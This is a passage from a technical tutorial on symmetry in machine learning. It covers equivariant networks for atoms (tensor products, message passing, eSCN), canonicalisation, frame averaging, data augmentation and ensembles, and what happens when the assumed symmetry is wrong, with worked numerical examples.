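The dot product stays the same, and the cross product rotates like any other vector. Each entry of the new symmetric matrix is an entry of the old one, moved and sometimes with its sign changed. The nine numbers have split into one for the dot product, three for the cross product and five for the symmetric matrix.

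This is the simplest interesting case of the *Clebsch-Gordan tensor product*, which combines features u and v of any two orders:

(u ⊗ v)^(ℓ)_m = Σ C^(ℓ,m)_(ℓ₁,m₁)(ℓ₂,m₂) u_(m₁) v_(m₂), summed over m₁ and m₂.

Here m labels the components of a feature, from −ℓ to ℓ. The coefficients C are fixed numbers that physicists tabulated for quantum mechanics. For two vectors, they reproduce the dot and cross products up to a constant. The output orders run from |ℓ₁ − ℓ₂| to ℓ₁ + ℓ₂. For example, the components of a vector and an order-2 feature have 15 products, which combine into features of orders 1, 2 and 3, with 3, 5 and 7 components respectively. A designer can discard the orders a network does not need.

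### Schur's lemma and the layers it allows

Tensor products matter because an equivariant linear layer cannot turn one type of feature into another. By *Schur's lemma*, an equivariant linear map between two different irreps is zero, and an equivariant linear map from an irrep to itself only multiplies it by a number. The second result holds over the complex numbers and, for rotations in space, also over the real numbers.

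A linear map that sends vectors to scalars equivariantly must be zero. A half-turn about the x-axis reverses the vector (0, 0, 1), so linearity requires the output to change sign, but a scalar has to stay the same under rotation. The same argument works for every other vector. A 3 × 3 matrix W that commutes with every rotation must be a number times the identity matrix. Turning about the z-axis leaves (0, 0, 1) unchanged, so it must also leave W(0, 0, 1) unchanged, which makes W(0, 0, 1) a multiple of (0, 0, 1). The other two axes give the same multiple, since rotations carry one axis to another.

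An equivariant linear layer can freely mix channels of the same order, but it cannot mix different orders, and it must treat all components of a channel alike. Thomas and colleagues call this layer *self-interaction* and write it as Σ_c′ W^(ℓ)_(cc′) V^(ℓ)_(c′m). The weights depend on the channels c and c′ and the order ℓ, but not on the component m. With 16 channels each of orders 0, 1 and 2, an atom has 16 × (1 + 3 + 5) = 144 numbers. An unconstrained layer would have 144² = 20,736 weights, while the equivariant one has 3 × 16² = 768. Because channels of the same order mix freely, symmetry does not single out any one channel as meaningful, which matters for interpreting the network.

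In the plane, an equivariant layer can rotate a pair by a fixed angle as well as rescale it, because rotations in the plane commute with one another. The layer's 2 × 2 matrix has rows (w, −w′) and (w′, w), with two free weights.

Between linear layers, Thomas and colleagues use a norm nonlinearity, which multiplies a feature V by η(‖V‖ + b). Here η is an ordinary function such as the ReLU, and b is a learned constant. If η is the ReLU and b = −4.5, the vector (3, 4, 0) has length 5 and shrinks by half to (1.5, 2, 0), while any vector shorter than 4.5 becomes zero.

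*A Survey of Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (Han, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes SEGNN, a network that uses gated nonlinearities instead. Its tensor product outputs extra scalars to control the gates, so a gate can respond to anything these scalars encode. For instance, it could suppress a vector next to a hydrogen atom and keep an equally long one next to an oxygen atom, whereas a norm nonlinearity would treat the two vectors alike.

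### One step of message passing

These parts are enough to build an interatomic potential. Each atom starts with scalar features that encode its chemical element, and in every layer it collects information from the atoms within some cutoff distance. Six ångströms is one such cutoff (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the length of a chemical bond). For atom a, the layer computes

m_a = Σ_b R(r_ab) · [Y(r̂_ab) ⊗ h_b].

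For each neighbour b, the program splits the relative position into a distance r_ab and a direction r̂_ab. A small network R, the *radial function*, turns the distance into a weight for each combination of orders. This network contains most of the parameters in Thomas and colleagues' model. The spherical harmonics Y encode the direction, and the tensor product combines them with the neighbour's features h_b. Self-interaction and a nonlinear function complete the layer. After the last layer, another small network turns each atom's scalars into an energy, and the model adds up these energies. The model can then get the forces by differentiating the total or, in a direct-force model, by reading them from a vector channel.

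Carbon dioxide is a straight molecule with the carbon in the middle. Let the oxygens lie in the directions (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) from the carbon, and set all weights and starting features to 1. At the carbon, the order-0 sum is 2, and the order-1 sum is (1, 0, 0) + (−1, 0, 0) = 0. Each direction contributes the same order-2 matrix, with 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3 on its diagonal, so the sum has 4/3, −2/3 and −2/3. Only the order-2 sum depends on the molecule's orientation. Water is bent, so the directions from its oxygen to the two hydrogens don't cancel, and the order-1 sum at the oxygen is nonzero.

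Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the guarantee on eight small shapes made of blocks, like three-dimensional Tetris pieces. They trained a network on the shapes, each in a single orientation, and it perfectly classified randomly rotated and shifted copies. Two of the shapes were mirror images of each other, which pairwise distances cannot distinguish because reflection preserves those distances.

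### Three families of networks

Networks for atoms differ mainly in which features they pass from atom to atom. *Invariant* networks pass only scalars. SchNet, an early example, uses the distances between atoms. DimeNet adds the angles between neighbouring edges, and GemNet also uses dihedral angles, which measure the twist in a chain of four atoms. None of these quantities changes under rotation, so the layers that process them need no constraint. An invariant model can still produce forces, either by differentiating its energy or by multiplying its scalar outputs by the edge directions.

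EGNN passes scalars too, but also keeps a vector at each atom, initially its position. It computes a scalar message m_ab from the two atoms' features and the squared distance between them, and then updates the vector:

x_a′ = x_a + γ Σ_b (x_a − x_b) φ(m_ab).

The difference x_a − x_b rotates with the molecule, and the learned function φ outputs a number that rotation leaves unchanged, so the update is equivariant. The constant γ sets the step size. This design takes little compute because it uses no spherical harmonics or Clebsch-Gordan coefficients. Later versions use several vectors per atom.

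Tensor field networks and their successors use orders of 2 and above. According to Han and colleagues, NequIP improved how these networks encode distance, and MACE went beyond interactions between pairs of atoms. eSEN, a more recent model, uses a form of the tensor product that needs less computation.

The families also differ in *body order*, the number of atoms on which a single message jointly depends. A distance involves two atoms, an angle three and a dihedral angle four. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, classify several networks by tensor order and body order, and the table extends their scheme to the other models:

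| Model | Geometry in a message | Tensor order | Body order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SchNet | distances | 0 | 2 |
| DimeNet | distances, angles | 0 | 3 |
| GemNet | distances, angles, dihedral angles | 0 | 4 |
| EGNN | distances, relative positions | 1 | 2 |
| Tensor field networks, NequIP, eSEN | distances, spherical harmonics | chosen by the designer | 2 |
| MACE | products of summed neighbour features | chosen by the designer | chosen by the designer |

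*On the Expressive Power of Geometric Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, Bodnar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the limits of a low body order with six identical atoms. The atoms form either a regular hexagon or two separate equilateral triangles whose sides are as long as the hexagon's. If only the nearest atoms are connected, every atom in both arrangements has two neighbours at the same distance. SchNet therefore cannot tell the arrangements apart, even though the angles are 120° in the hexagon and 60° in the triangles.

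Listing all angles takes a lot of computation when atoms have many neighbours, and listing dihedral angles takes even more. In the formula that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh give for GemNet, each message is a sum over neighbours of the receiving atom and neighbours of those neighbours. With 30 neighbours per atom, each message has more than 800 terms.

A shortcut is to sum over the neighbours first and multiply afterwards. Let A be the sum of the unit vectors from an atom to its two neighbours. Its squared length is 2 + 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so it is 1 in the hexagon and 3 in the triangles. With more neighbours, squaring A covers every pair at once, and a product of three such sums covers every triple. A norm nonlinearity already supplies the squared case. MACE builds on the *atomic cluster expansion*, a method from physics that develops this idea systematically. Joshi and colleagues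 state that the expansion gives a complete set of scalars up to any chosen body order. They also show that each increase in body order, up to five, separates some structures that the order below cannot.

### What higher orders distinguish

A network that computes identical features for two structures must predict the same energy for both, so it matters which structures a network can tell apart. Joshi and colleagues studied this with a geometric version of the Weisfeiler-Leman test, a standard way to compare graphs. The standard test labels each node by its surroundings, then repeats this with the new labels, so information spreads one step further each time. In the geometric version, each node also passes on how its surroundings are oriented. No equivariant message-passing network can tell apart structures that this test cannot, and a restricted test that passes on only labels sets the corresponding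 limit for invariant networks.

If four atoms lie in a row and one more atom is attached at an angle to each end, the two end atoms may be on the same side of the row or on opposite sides. Each atom's immediate neighbourhood is the same in both cases except for its orientation, so an invariant network restricted to such neighbourhoods cannot distinguish the two arrangements, however many layers it has. For the same reason, it cannot compute dihedral angles or the volume of a box around the molecule. An equivariant network can pass the direction of one end along the row and compare it with the direction of the other end.

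In theory, three equivariant layers are enough for this chain. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, trained networks sometimes needed more layers, and all of them tended to need more on longer chains. The problem was worst for EGNN, which compresses all geometric information into a single vector.

Invariant networks can overcome this limitation in two ways. One is to let every atom exchange messages with every other. Joshi and colleagues prove that the invariant test then becomes as powerful as the equivariant one, but exchanging that many messages is practical only for small molecules. The other is to supply the missing information directly, as GemNet does by taking dihedral angles as inputs.

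Tensor order also limits what equivariant networks can distinguish. In carbon dioxide, the two bond directions cancel at order 1, and in structures with more symmetry the directions cancel at higher orders too. Joshi and colleagues took structures that look the same after 1/n of a full turn and trained single-layer networks to distinguish two orientations of each. For n = 2, networks limited to order 1 scored 50%, no better than guessing, while those with order 2 scored 100%. Networks needed order 3 for n = 3, order 5 for n = 5 and order 10 for n = 10. Low orders fail for the same reason that slow waves cannot reproduce a rapidly repeating pattern in sound or images.

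These structures are a hard test because they are exactly symmetric. Atoms in a simulation vibrate, so the low-order features seldom vanish completely, but they can be weak. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the limitation may matter for crystals, which have repeating structures of this kind.

### Aligning each edge with an axis

The tensor product takes much more computation at high orders. If all features and filters have orders up to L, there are about L³ combinations of input, filter and output order, and each involves up to about L³ combinations of components. The computation therefore grows as L⁶, so doubling L multiplies it by about 64. Most networks of this kind used orders only up to 1 or 2.

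Passaro and Zitnick (2023), in *Reducing SO(3) Convolutions to SO(2) for Efficient Equivariant GNNs*, reduced the growth in computation to L³. Before computing a message, their network, eSCN, rotates the neighbouring atom's features so that the edge between the two atoms lies along the y-axis. It then computes the message and rotates the result back. Because the network is equivariant, these rotations do not change the final message. A similar method was already common in computational electromagnetics, where it is known as "point and shoot".

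The saving comes from the spherical harmonics, because for a direction along the y-axis only one component of each order is nonzero (m = 0, if we measure the harmonics from that axis). Most terms of the tensor product are therefore zero, and an input component m can affect only the output components m and −m. Geometrically, once the edge is fixed, the only rotations left are those about the edge, which reduces the three-dimensional problem to a two-dimensional one. Each pair of components m and −m rotates like the pair of filter responses with k = m, and its layer has the same 2 × 2 form, with rows (w, −w′) and (w′, w).

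Suppose the neighbour has one vector feature v = (v_x, v_y, v_z) and the message should also be a vector. A roll about the y-axis leaves v_y unchanged and rotates the pair (v_x, v_z), so the layer can multiply v_y by one weight and use two more to rescale and rotate the pair. The full tensor product also has three weights here, for filters of order 0, 1 and 2. These weights multiply v, the cross product of the edge direction with v, and a combination of v and its part along the edge. The two descriptions cover the same set of layers. Passaro and Zitnick prove this for all orders, so the network can learn the weights of the simpler form directly, without using the Clebsch-Gordan coefficients.

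The equivalence holds for this convolution, but eSCN's aggregation step is only approximately equivariant, according to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023). This step comes from eSCN's predecessor, SCN, which updates features with a discrete transform on the sphere. A likely cause is that a nonlinear function creates detail too fine for the sampled points to capture, much like aliasing on a pixel grid.

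Later models adopted the aligned convolution, including *EquiformerV2* (2023), which uses it in a transformer, and eSEN, which reduces the computation further. In the version Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained, features had orders up to 4, but the aligned layers processed only components with m between −2 and 2. This drops the finest detail around each edge but keeps the detail along it.

### Designs in use in 2026

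None of the three families has displaced the others. *MatRIS* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that equivariant models reach the highest accuracy on many benchmarks, with eSEN and EquiformerV2 among the leaders. UMA, a family of models for both molecules and materials, is built on eSEN. Invariant designs also remain competitive. The MatRIS model is one, and it uses attention over triples of atoms and computes forces as the gradient of its energy.

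Zhou and colleagues, who developed MatRIS, compared its training time with that of other models on Matbench-Discovery, a benchmark in which models predict which of about 256,000 crystal structures are stable. They estimated that training the leading eSEN model would take 335 days on a single graphics processor, and an EquiformerV2 model 228 days. They reported that versions of MatRIS with comparable accuracy trained 6.4 and 13 times more efficiently, a result in which they had an interest. They also attribute the equivariant models' long training times partly to model size and long training schedules, so tensor products do not account for the whole difference.

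Other developers use unconstrained models such as Orb, which process raw relative positions and learn the symmetry from randomly rotated examples. Zhou and colleagues find that these models run as fast as invariant models and are competitive on several benchmarks, but they cite studies in which such models mispredicted certain physical properties.

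## Getting symmetry without constraining every layer

Designers of equivariant networks have to work out new layers for each symmetry group. Other methods keep the layers of an ordinary network and change its inputs, outputs or training.

A picture of 2 × 2 pixels is enough to compare them. Read clockwise from the top left, its pixels form a list of four values, and a clockwise quarter-turn is a cyclic shift of that list. Let a simple function f stand in for an unconstrained network. It multiplies the top two pixels and adds twice the bottom-right one, so its output depends on the orientation of the picture:

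| Picture | (1, 2, 4, 8) | (8, 1, 2, 4) | (4, 8, 1, 2) | (2, 4, 8, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of f | 10 | 12 | 34 | 24 |

### Averaging over the group

The most direct remedy is to run f on all four versions and average the results:

ψ(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(g⁻¹x),

where |G| is the number of transformations. The average is 20. Turning the picture first gives the same four outputs in a different order, so the average is still 20. The invariance is exact for any f, even an untrained one, but each prediction takes four runs of the network.

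If the network f outlines a tumour, the program has to turn each outline back before averaging, which gives (1/|G|) Σ_g g f(g⁻¹x). If f is already equivariant, averaging leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, as *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* notes, the average is the closest equivariant function to f in the least-squares sense.

The group can be too large to average over in full. A set of 100 points has 100! orderings, and there are infinitely many rotations. A program can average over a random sample instead, but the symmetry is then only approximate and may be very poor. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, turned handwritten digits into sets of 100 points in random order and trained an ordinary network to recognise them. Averaging over 25 random orderings gave 22.6% accuracy,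 compared with 25.5% for a network with no invariance.

### Averaging over a few poses

Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, showed that a small part of the group can be enough if the choice depends on the input. A *frame* assigns to each input x a set of transformations F(x), and this set has to turn with the input: F(gx) = gF(x). The model then averages over the frame only:

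ψ(x) = (1/|F(x)|) Σ f(g⁻¹x), with g in F(x).

For the small picture, one frame consists of the two poses in which the diagonal with the larger total runs from top left to bottom right. These are (8, 1, 2, 4) and (2, 4, 8, 1), so the output is (12 + 24)/2 = 18. All four versions of the picture give the same two poses, so the output is exactly invariant, with half as many evaluations as the full average.

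For a molecule, Puny and colleagues move the centre of the atoms to the origin and find the three perpendicular axes along which the positions vary most, second most and least. Each axis can point either way, which gives eight poses, or four if the model should respect rotations but not reflections. The method fails when the positions vary equally along two axes. In carbon dioxide, whose atoms lie in a line, any two perpendicular directions at right angles to that line would work equally well. Exact ties are rare, but when two axes are nearly tied, moving an atom slightly can rotate them by a large angle.

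Averaging over a frame does not reduce expressive power. Puny and colleagues prove that if a type of network can approximate an equivariant function, its frame-averaged version can too.

### Choosing a single pose

*Canonicalisation* is the case of one pose per input. Let c(x) be the transformation that leads from the standard pose to x. The model undoes it, applies f and, if the output should be equivariant, transforms the result back:

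φ(x) = c(x) f(c(x)⁻¹x).

Suppose the standard pose has the brightest pixel at the top left. All four versions then become (8, 1, 2, 4) and give the output 12, so the result is exactly invariant. This takes one run of f, plus one step to find the pose.

The brightest pixel would be a poor guide in a real photograph. According to *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024), Kaba and colleagues proposed learning c together with f instead of designing it by hand. A small equivariant network can compute c, or an ordinary network can score every turned copy of the input and the program picks the best-scoring one. Turning the input only changes the order of the copies, so the program still picks the same one. The scoring network can be much smaller than f, so it adds little computation.

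*Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023) points out that the learned poses keep changing while c is learning, so f still sees its training pictures in many orientations.

No c can be fully equivariant on inputs that have a symmetry of their own. For example, the picture (5, 1, 5, 1) looks the same after a half-turn h, so c would have to satisfy c(x) = c(hx) = h c(x), which is impossible. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) describes the usual solution, *relaxed equivariance*, which requires the pose to be right only up to the input's own symmetries. The remaining ambiguity in pose doesn't affect invariant outputs, because f receives the same picture in both poses, but it can affect equivariant ones. If f outlines only the upper of two identical spots, the model will outline an arbitrary one of them and miss the other.

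### Why the pose can jump

A more serious weakness affects inputs with no symmetry. If (1, 2, 4, 8) fades gradually into its turned copy (8, 1, 2, 4), equivariance requires the poses at the two ends to differ by a quarter-turn. But c can take only four values, one for each turn, so it has to jump somewhere along the way. None of the pictures in between looks the same after a turn, so the picture that f receives changes abruptly at the jump.

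With the brightest-pixel rule, this happens 7/11 of the way through, at about (5.45, 1.36, 2.73, 5.45), where the first and last pixels tie. Just before the tie, f receives (5.45, 5.45, 1.36, 2.73) and outputs about 32.5. Just after it, f receives (5.45, 1.36, 2.73, 5.45) and outputs about 12.9. The output jumps even though the input has hardly changed and f is smooth.

A cleverer rule would only move the jump. A frame with two poses also has a jump. To avoid it, the set of poses would have to stay the same throughout the fade while also turning with the picture, but a quarter-turn leaves only the full set of four poses unchanged.

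Dym and colleagues prove this for finite groups in general, provided that the inputs without symmetries of their own form one connected region. For n points in a plane or in space, the only frame that always preserves continuity is the full set of n! orderings. They also use algebraic topology to show that no continuous canonicalisation exists for rotations of two or more labelled points in the plane, or three or more in space. In the plane, no frame with a limited number of poses works either. Continuous canonicalisation is easy in some cases, such as subtracting the centre of a set of points to remove translations, or sorting a list of numbers.

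They also found such jumps in a trained canonicalisation model for sets of points. A jump would be especially problematic in an interatomic potential, because the force is calculated from the gradient of the energy, which is undefined at a jump.

Their remedy, a *weighted frame*, replaces the plain average with Σ_i w_i(x) f(g_i⁻¹x), where the weights add up to 1 and change continuously with the input. For points in the plane, pose i is the input rotated so that point i lies on the positive x-axis. Its weight depends on the ratio of point i's distance from the origin to the farthest point's distance. The weight falls to zero before point i reaches the origin, where the point's direction would be undefined.

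The same idea works for the small picture. Each pixel contributes the pose that puts it at the top left, weighted by the pixel's brightness. The weight is zero for pixels up to half the maximum brightness and rises above that. For (1, 2, 4, 8), only the brightest pixel's pose has a nonzero weight, so the output is still 12. At the tie, two poses have a weight of one half each, and the output is about 22.7, a value it approaches smoothly from both sides.

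The construction requires more runs of f, because n points need up to n poses in the plane and n(n − 1) in space. In the experiment with handwritten digits, sorting the points from left to right, which is discontinuous, gave an accuracy of 85.6%. The better of two weighted frames reached 88.7% with 25 sampled poses per digit, but only 74.2% with one.

*Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) avoids the jumps differently, by using the task network to choose the pose. For instance, the program could pick the pose that gives the largest output of f, which is 34 for the small picture. When two poses tie, their outputs are equal, so switching between them doesn't change the result. However, the program has to run f on every candidate pose.

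### A pose for every atom

A single pose for a whole molecule depends on all its atoms, however far apart they are. *Local canonicalisation* instead gives each atom i its own axes, in the form of a rotation matrix R_i (possibly with a reflection) computed from the geometry of the input. Atoms with different axes then have to translate the messages they exchange. Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025), in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, write one layer as

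f_i′ = ⊕_j φ(ρ(R_iR_j⁻¹)f_j, R_i(x_i − x_j)).

Here ⊕ combines the messages from the neighbours j, and φ is any ordinary network. The matrix ρ(R_iR_j⁻¹) converts the features f_j from atom j's axes to atom i's. If the molecule rotates by g, each R_i becomes R_ig⁻¹ and each position x_i becomes gx_i. The rotation cancels in both inputs of φ, so the symmetry is exact without constraining φ.

Gerhartz and colleagues used this method to build a transformer modelled on Equiformer, an equivariant network that uses tensor products. Their transformer ran four to five times faster than Equiformer but had somewhat larger errors on the molecular properties they compared. Local axes can be ambiguous too, for example at the carbon atom in carbon dioxide.

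A model can also canonicalise, or standardise, its features inside the network. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (Rahman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this to help image networks handle objects that change size separately, such as a dog that grows while its background stays the same. These changes do not form a group, because a growing object can hide another, which cannot be undone. The paper therefore approximates the changes with a group of smooth stretchings and canonicalises the features of each layer. The method guarantees equivariance only for the stretchings, not for the real changes in size.

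### Learning from transformed examples

*Data augmentation* changes only how the network f is trained. The training program applies a random transformation g to each example x and its label y, and minimises the average error between f(gx) and gy. The architecture stays the same, and each prediction still takes one run of f. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites AlphaFold3 as a prominent example. This protein structure model relies on augmentation, whereas its predecessor had an equivariant architecture.

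Augmentation doesn't guarantee exact symmetry, even if the network fits every training example perfectly. Suppose the training set consists of the four versions of the small picture, all with the label 20. A network that adds 5 to the sum of the pixels fits them all and is invariant. If it also added (a − 1)(a − 2)(a − 4)(a − 8), where a is the top-left pixel, it would still fit perfectly, because this term is zero for all four pictures. But it would no longer be invariant, because its output for (3, 0, 0, 0) would be 18 before a quarter-turn and 72 after it. Real networks seldom fail in such a simple way, but the training doesn't rule it out.

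How well augmentation works depends on the symmetry. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a small transformer on sets of points and a limited number of transformed copies of them. It learned invariance to rotations, shifts and rescalings from far fewer copies than it needed for transformations that distort angles.

A *symmetry loss* makes the aim explicit by adding a penalty to the ordinary training error:

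total loss = α · (error on the task) + β · (departure from equivariance).

*Improving Equivariance in State-of-the-Art Supervised Depth and Normal Predictors* (2023) compares the predictions for several transformed copies with their average, after adjusting for the transformations. For the small picture, the outputs 10, 12, 34 and 24 differ from their average of 20 by −10, −8, 14 and 4, so the penalty, which is the mean of the squared differences, is 94. The penalty doesn't depend on the label, and it is zero only when all four outputs agree.

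*Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (Elhag, Rusch and colleagues, 2024) compares f(gx) with the transformed label instead. Augmentation is the special case with α = 0 and β = 1. A larger β brings the network closer to equivariance, but only on inputs like those in training. The paper's transformers trained up to 2.5 times faster than equivariant baselines and made predictions up to ten times faster.

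To measure what such a network has learned, Elhag and colleagues define an *equivariance error*, the average distance between f(gx) and ρ(g)f(x) over 100 random rotations. Their experiments use a variant that averages the two terms separately over the rotations before comparing them. They found that the two measures behaved very similarly, but the variant is a weaker test. For a function that doubles only the x-coordinate of a vector, both averages tend to zero, so the variant's error is close to zero even though the function isn't equivariant.

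### Ensembles that are equivariant on average

An *ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks that started training from different random weights. Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that augmentation can make this average exactly equivariant even though the individual networks are not. The result holds at every stage of training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. But it requires an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely wide networks, a finite symmetry group, and training on every transformed copy of every example.

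*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes several of these assumptions and gives a simpler explanation. Turning a picture has the same effect on a network's output as turning the network's weights the other way. So every network has twins, each of which gives a turned picture the output that the original network gives the upright one. One twin of f multiplies the two right-hand pixels and adds twice the bottom-left one. For (1, 2, 4, 8), f and its three twins output 10, 24, 34 and 12, which again average 20. If all twins are equally likely at the start, training on randomly turned examples keeps them equally likely, and their differences cancel in the ensemble's average. The ensemble in effect averages over the group, using different networks instead of different pictures.

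This proof covers networks of any width, ordinary stochastic training and infinite groups such as rotations, but it still concerns the average over infinitely many networks. It also requires equivariant nonlinear functions, symmetrically distributed starting weights (the usual Gaussian ones work) and an architecture that allows all the twins. A convolutional network whose filter window is lopsided fails the last condition, because rotating a filter moves some of its weights outside the window.

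Finite ensembles come fairly close to exact invariance. Gerken and Kessel trained networks on images of clothing in all four orientations, tested them on handwritten digits, and counted how many orientations of each digit received the same class as the upright one. Single networks averaged 3.41 out of 4, and ensembles of 100 averaged 3.85. An equivariant network and a canonicalised one both scored 4. With 16 orientations, where rotating an image requires interpolating between pixels, the ensemble scored 15.2, the equivariant network 15.1 and the canonicalised one 12.4.

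*Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) shows that, at infinite width, the average prediction of suitable networks trained with data augmentation equals that of group convolutional networks. The result does not guarantee that a single network trained with augmentation will make the same predictions.

| Method | Symmetry | Extra cost | Any architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group averaging | Exact if the average covers the whole group | One run per transformation: 4 for quarter-turns | Yes |
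| Frame averaging | Exact where the frame is defined, but can jump | One run per pose: usually 4 for a rotating molecule | Yes |
| Weighted frames | Exact and continuous for invariant outputs | Up to n(n − 1) runs for n points in space | Yes |
| Canonicalisation | Exact for inputs without symmetries of their own, but can jump | Finding the pose | Yes |
| Local canonicalisation | Exact where the axes are defined | Finding axes for each atom and converting messages | Any message-passing network |
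| Data augmentation | Approximate | None after training | Yes |
| Symmetry loss | Approximate | None after training; extra runs during it | Yes |
| Ensemble with augmentation | Exact only for the average of infinitely many networks | Training and running every member | Most |

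## When the assumed symmetry is false or too strong

In all of these methods, the designer chooses the symmetry group in advance. If the task does not have that symmetry, the model makes errors that training cannot remove. Even the right group can be too restrictive, because an equivariant network cannot produce an output with less symmetry than its input.

### Symmetric inputs force symmetric outputs

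The proof is short. If a transformation g leaves the input unchanged, so that gx = x, then

f(x) = f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x),

and g leaves the output unchanged too. Lin, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks*, call this Curie's principle.

Suppose a network has to deform a square with corners (±1, ±1) into a wide rectangle with corners (±1.5, ±0.5). A quarter-turn leaves the square unchanged but turns the wide rectangle into a tall one. A network equivariant to quarter-turns therefore cannot turn the square into either rectangle, even if the square is its only training example. Its best output in the least-squares sense is the original square. The reverse task does not have this problem, because every symmetry of the rectangle is also a symmetry of the square.

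Interchangeable nodes of a graph cause the same difficulty. Swapping the two oxygens in the graph of carbon dioxide changes nothing, so an equivariant network computes the same features for both. If the task is to choose one oxygen to replace with sulphur, the network gives both the same score. Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking* that this is a particular problem for generative models, which often have to build an irregular object from a highly symmetric starting point.

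The output can also have more symmetry than the input, which loses information. Lin and colleagues worked out when this happens to k atoms spaced evenly on a circle around a central atom. Joshi and colleagues had found that features need an order of at least k to record how such a structure is turned. Lin and colleagues show that a high order is not always enough for networks that also respect reflections. For a triangle (k = 3), features of order 3 keep all the information, but features of order 4 record only the triangle's plane, not how it is turned within it. Features of order 6 cannot distinguish the triangle from a copy turned by 60°. Including order 3 alongside the other orders avoids these losses.

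### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, classify how a model's symmetry can relate to a task. Let f now be the true function, and take an input x that occurs in the data and a transformation g. The model's equivariance is *correct* at that point if gx also occurs and f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x). It is *incorrect* if gx occurs but the equation fails, and *extrinsic* if gx never occurs. One task can contain all three types, as printed digits do under a half-turn:

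| Digit | After a half-turn | Invariance to half-turns |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | correct |
| 6 | 9 | incorrect |
| 4 | not a digit | extrinsic |

Incorrect equivariance puts a floor under the error. An invariant classifier gives one answer for a whole orbit, so the best it can do is choose the label with the most probability there. Every input in the orbit with another label counts as an error. Wang and colleagues write this unavoidable error as

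k(Gx) = min_y ∫ p(z) · 1[f(z) ≠ y] dz, with z running over the orbit Gx.

Here p is the probability density of the data, and the bracket is 1 where the true label differs from y and 0 elsewhere. The total error is at least the sum (or integral) of k over all orbits.

If every 6 becomes a 9 after a half-turn and the two are equally frequent, each orbit is half sixes and half nines. A classifier invariant to half-turns gets half of the sixes and nines wrong, which is no better than guessing between the two. If 70% of these digits were sixes, it could answer "6" every time and be wrong for 30%. With all ten digits equally frequent, sixes and nines make up a fifth of the data, so accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

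Wang and colleagues tested this with a network invariant to all eight symmetries of a square. It scored 92.5% on printed digits, compared with 96.6% for an unconstrained network. Its accuracy was 63% on sixes and 76% on nines. These results are slightly above the theoretical ceiling, probably because a rotated 9 is not exactly a 6 in some fonts. Sixes and nines were much easier to tell apart on handwritten digits, but accuracy on twos fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. This is because a flipped 2 can look like a 5.

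When an invariant model predicts a number, its minimum mean squared error is the variance of the correct answer within each orbit, averaged over the data. For example, if the four orientations of a picture are equally likely and their correct answers are 10, 12, 34 and 24, the minimum is 94.

Extrinsic equivariance creates no contradiction, since the model's answers for inputs that never occur don't count as errors. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), which introduced the three categories, suggested that it may even help. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample similar to the following. The points (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) belong to one class, and (1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, −1) to the other, so the sign of the third coordinate separates the classes. A linear model invariant to reversing that sign has to ignore the third coordinate, and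 no straight line in the remaining plane classifies more than three of the four points correctly. A nonlinear invariant model could still succeed by multiplying the first two coordinates, so the false symmetry makes this task harder but not impossible.

### Handedness

Many molecules, like hands, cannot be rotated into their mirror images. The two forms have the same energy in empty space, so invariance to reflections is correct for an interatomic potential's energy. But they can have different effects in the body, whose own molecules are handed. A model invariant to reflections satisfies f(Mx) = f(x) for any reflection M, so it must predict the same effect for both forms.

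A robot in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments had a similar problem. It had to either stack two objects or sort them by pushing one to the left and the other to the right. Its control network was equivariant to flipping the scene from side to side, which is correct for stacking but makes left and right indistinguishable for sorting. When a fraction c of the tasks were stacking, the robot's success rate could not exceed 0.5 + 0.5c, and the measured rates were close to this limit.

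A network can respect reflections and still tell a molecule's two mirror-image forms apart if its output is equivariant instead of invariant. For three vectors a, b and c, the product a · (b × c) stays the same under rotation but changes sign under reflection. It is 1 for (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and −1 after a reflection that reverses the first vector. Physicists call such a number a *pseudoscalar*, and its sign can label the two forms. If a rotation turns a molecule into its mirror image, the pseudoscalar must equal its own negative, so it is zero.

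Networks that respect reflections therefore label each feature by its *parity*, which records whether reflection causes an extra sign change. The vectors (1, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 4) have the cross product (8, −4, −2). Reversing the z-axis changes the second vector to (2, 2, −4) and the cross product to (−8, 4, −2), whereas an ordinary vector would become (8, −4, 2). A network built only for rotations can add a cross product to a force, which a network that respects reflections cannot do. The rotation-only network can therefore distinguish the two mirror-image forms by an ordinary scalar, but it has to learn from examples that they have the same energy, and it may learn this only approximately.

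### Symmetries that nearly hold

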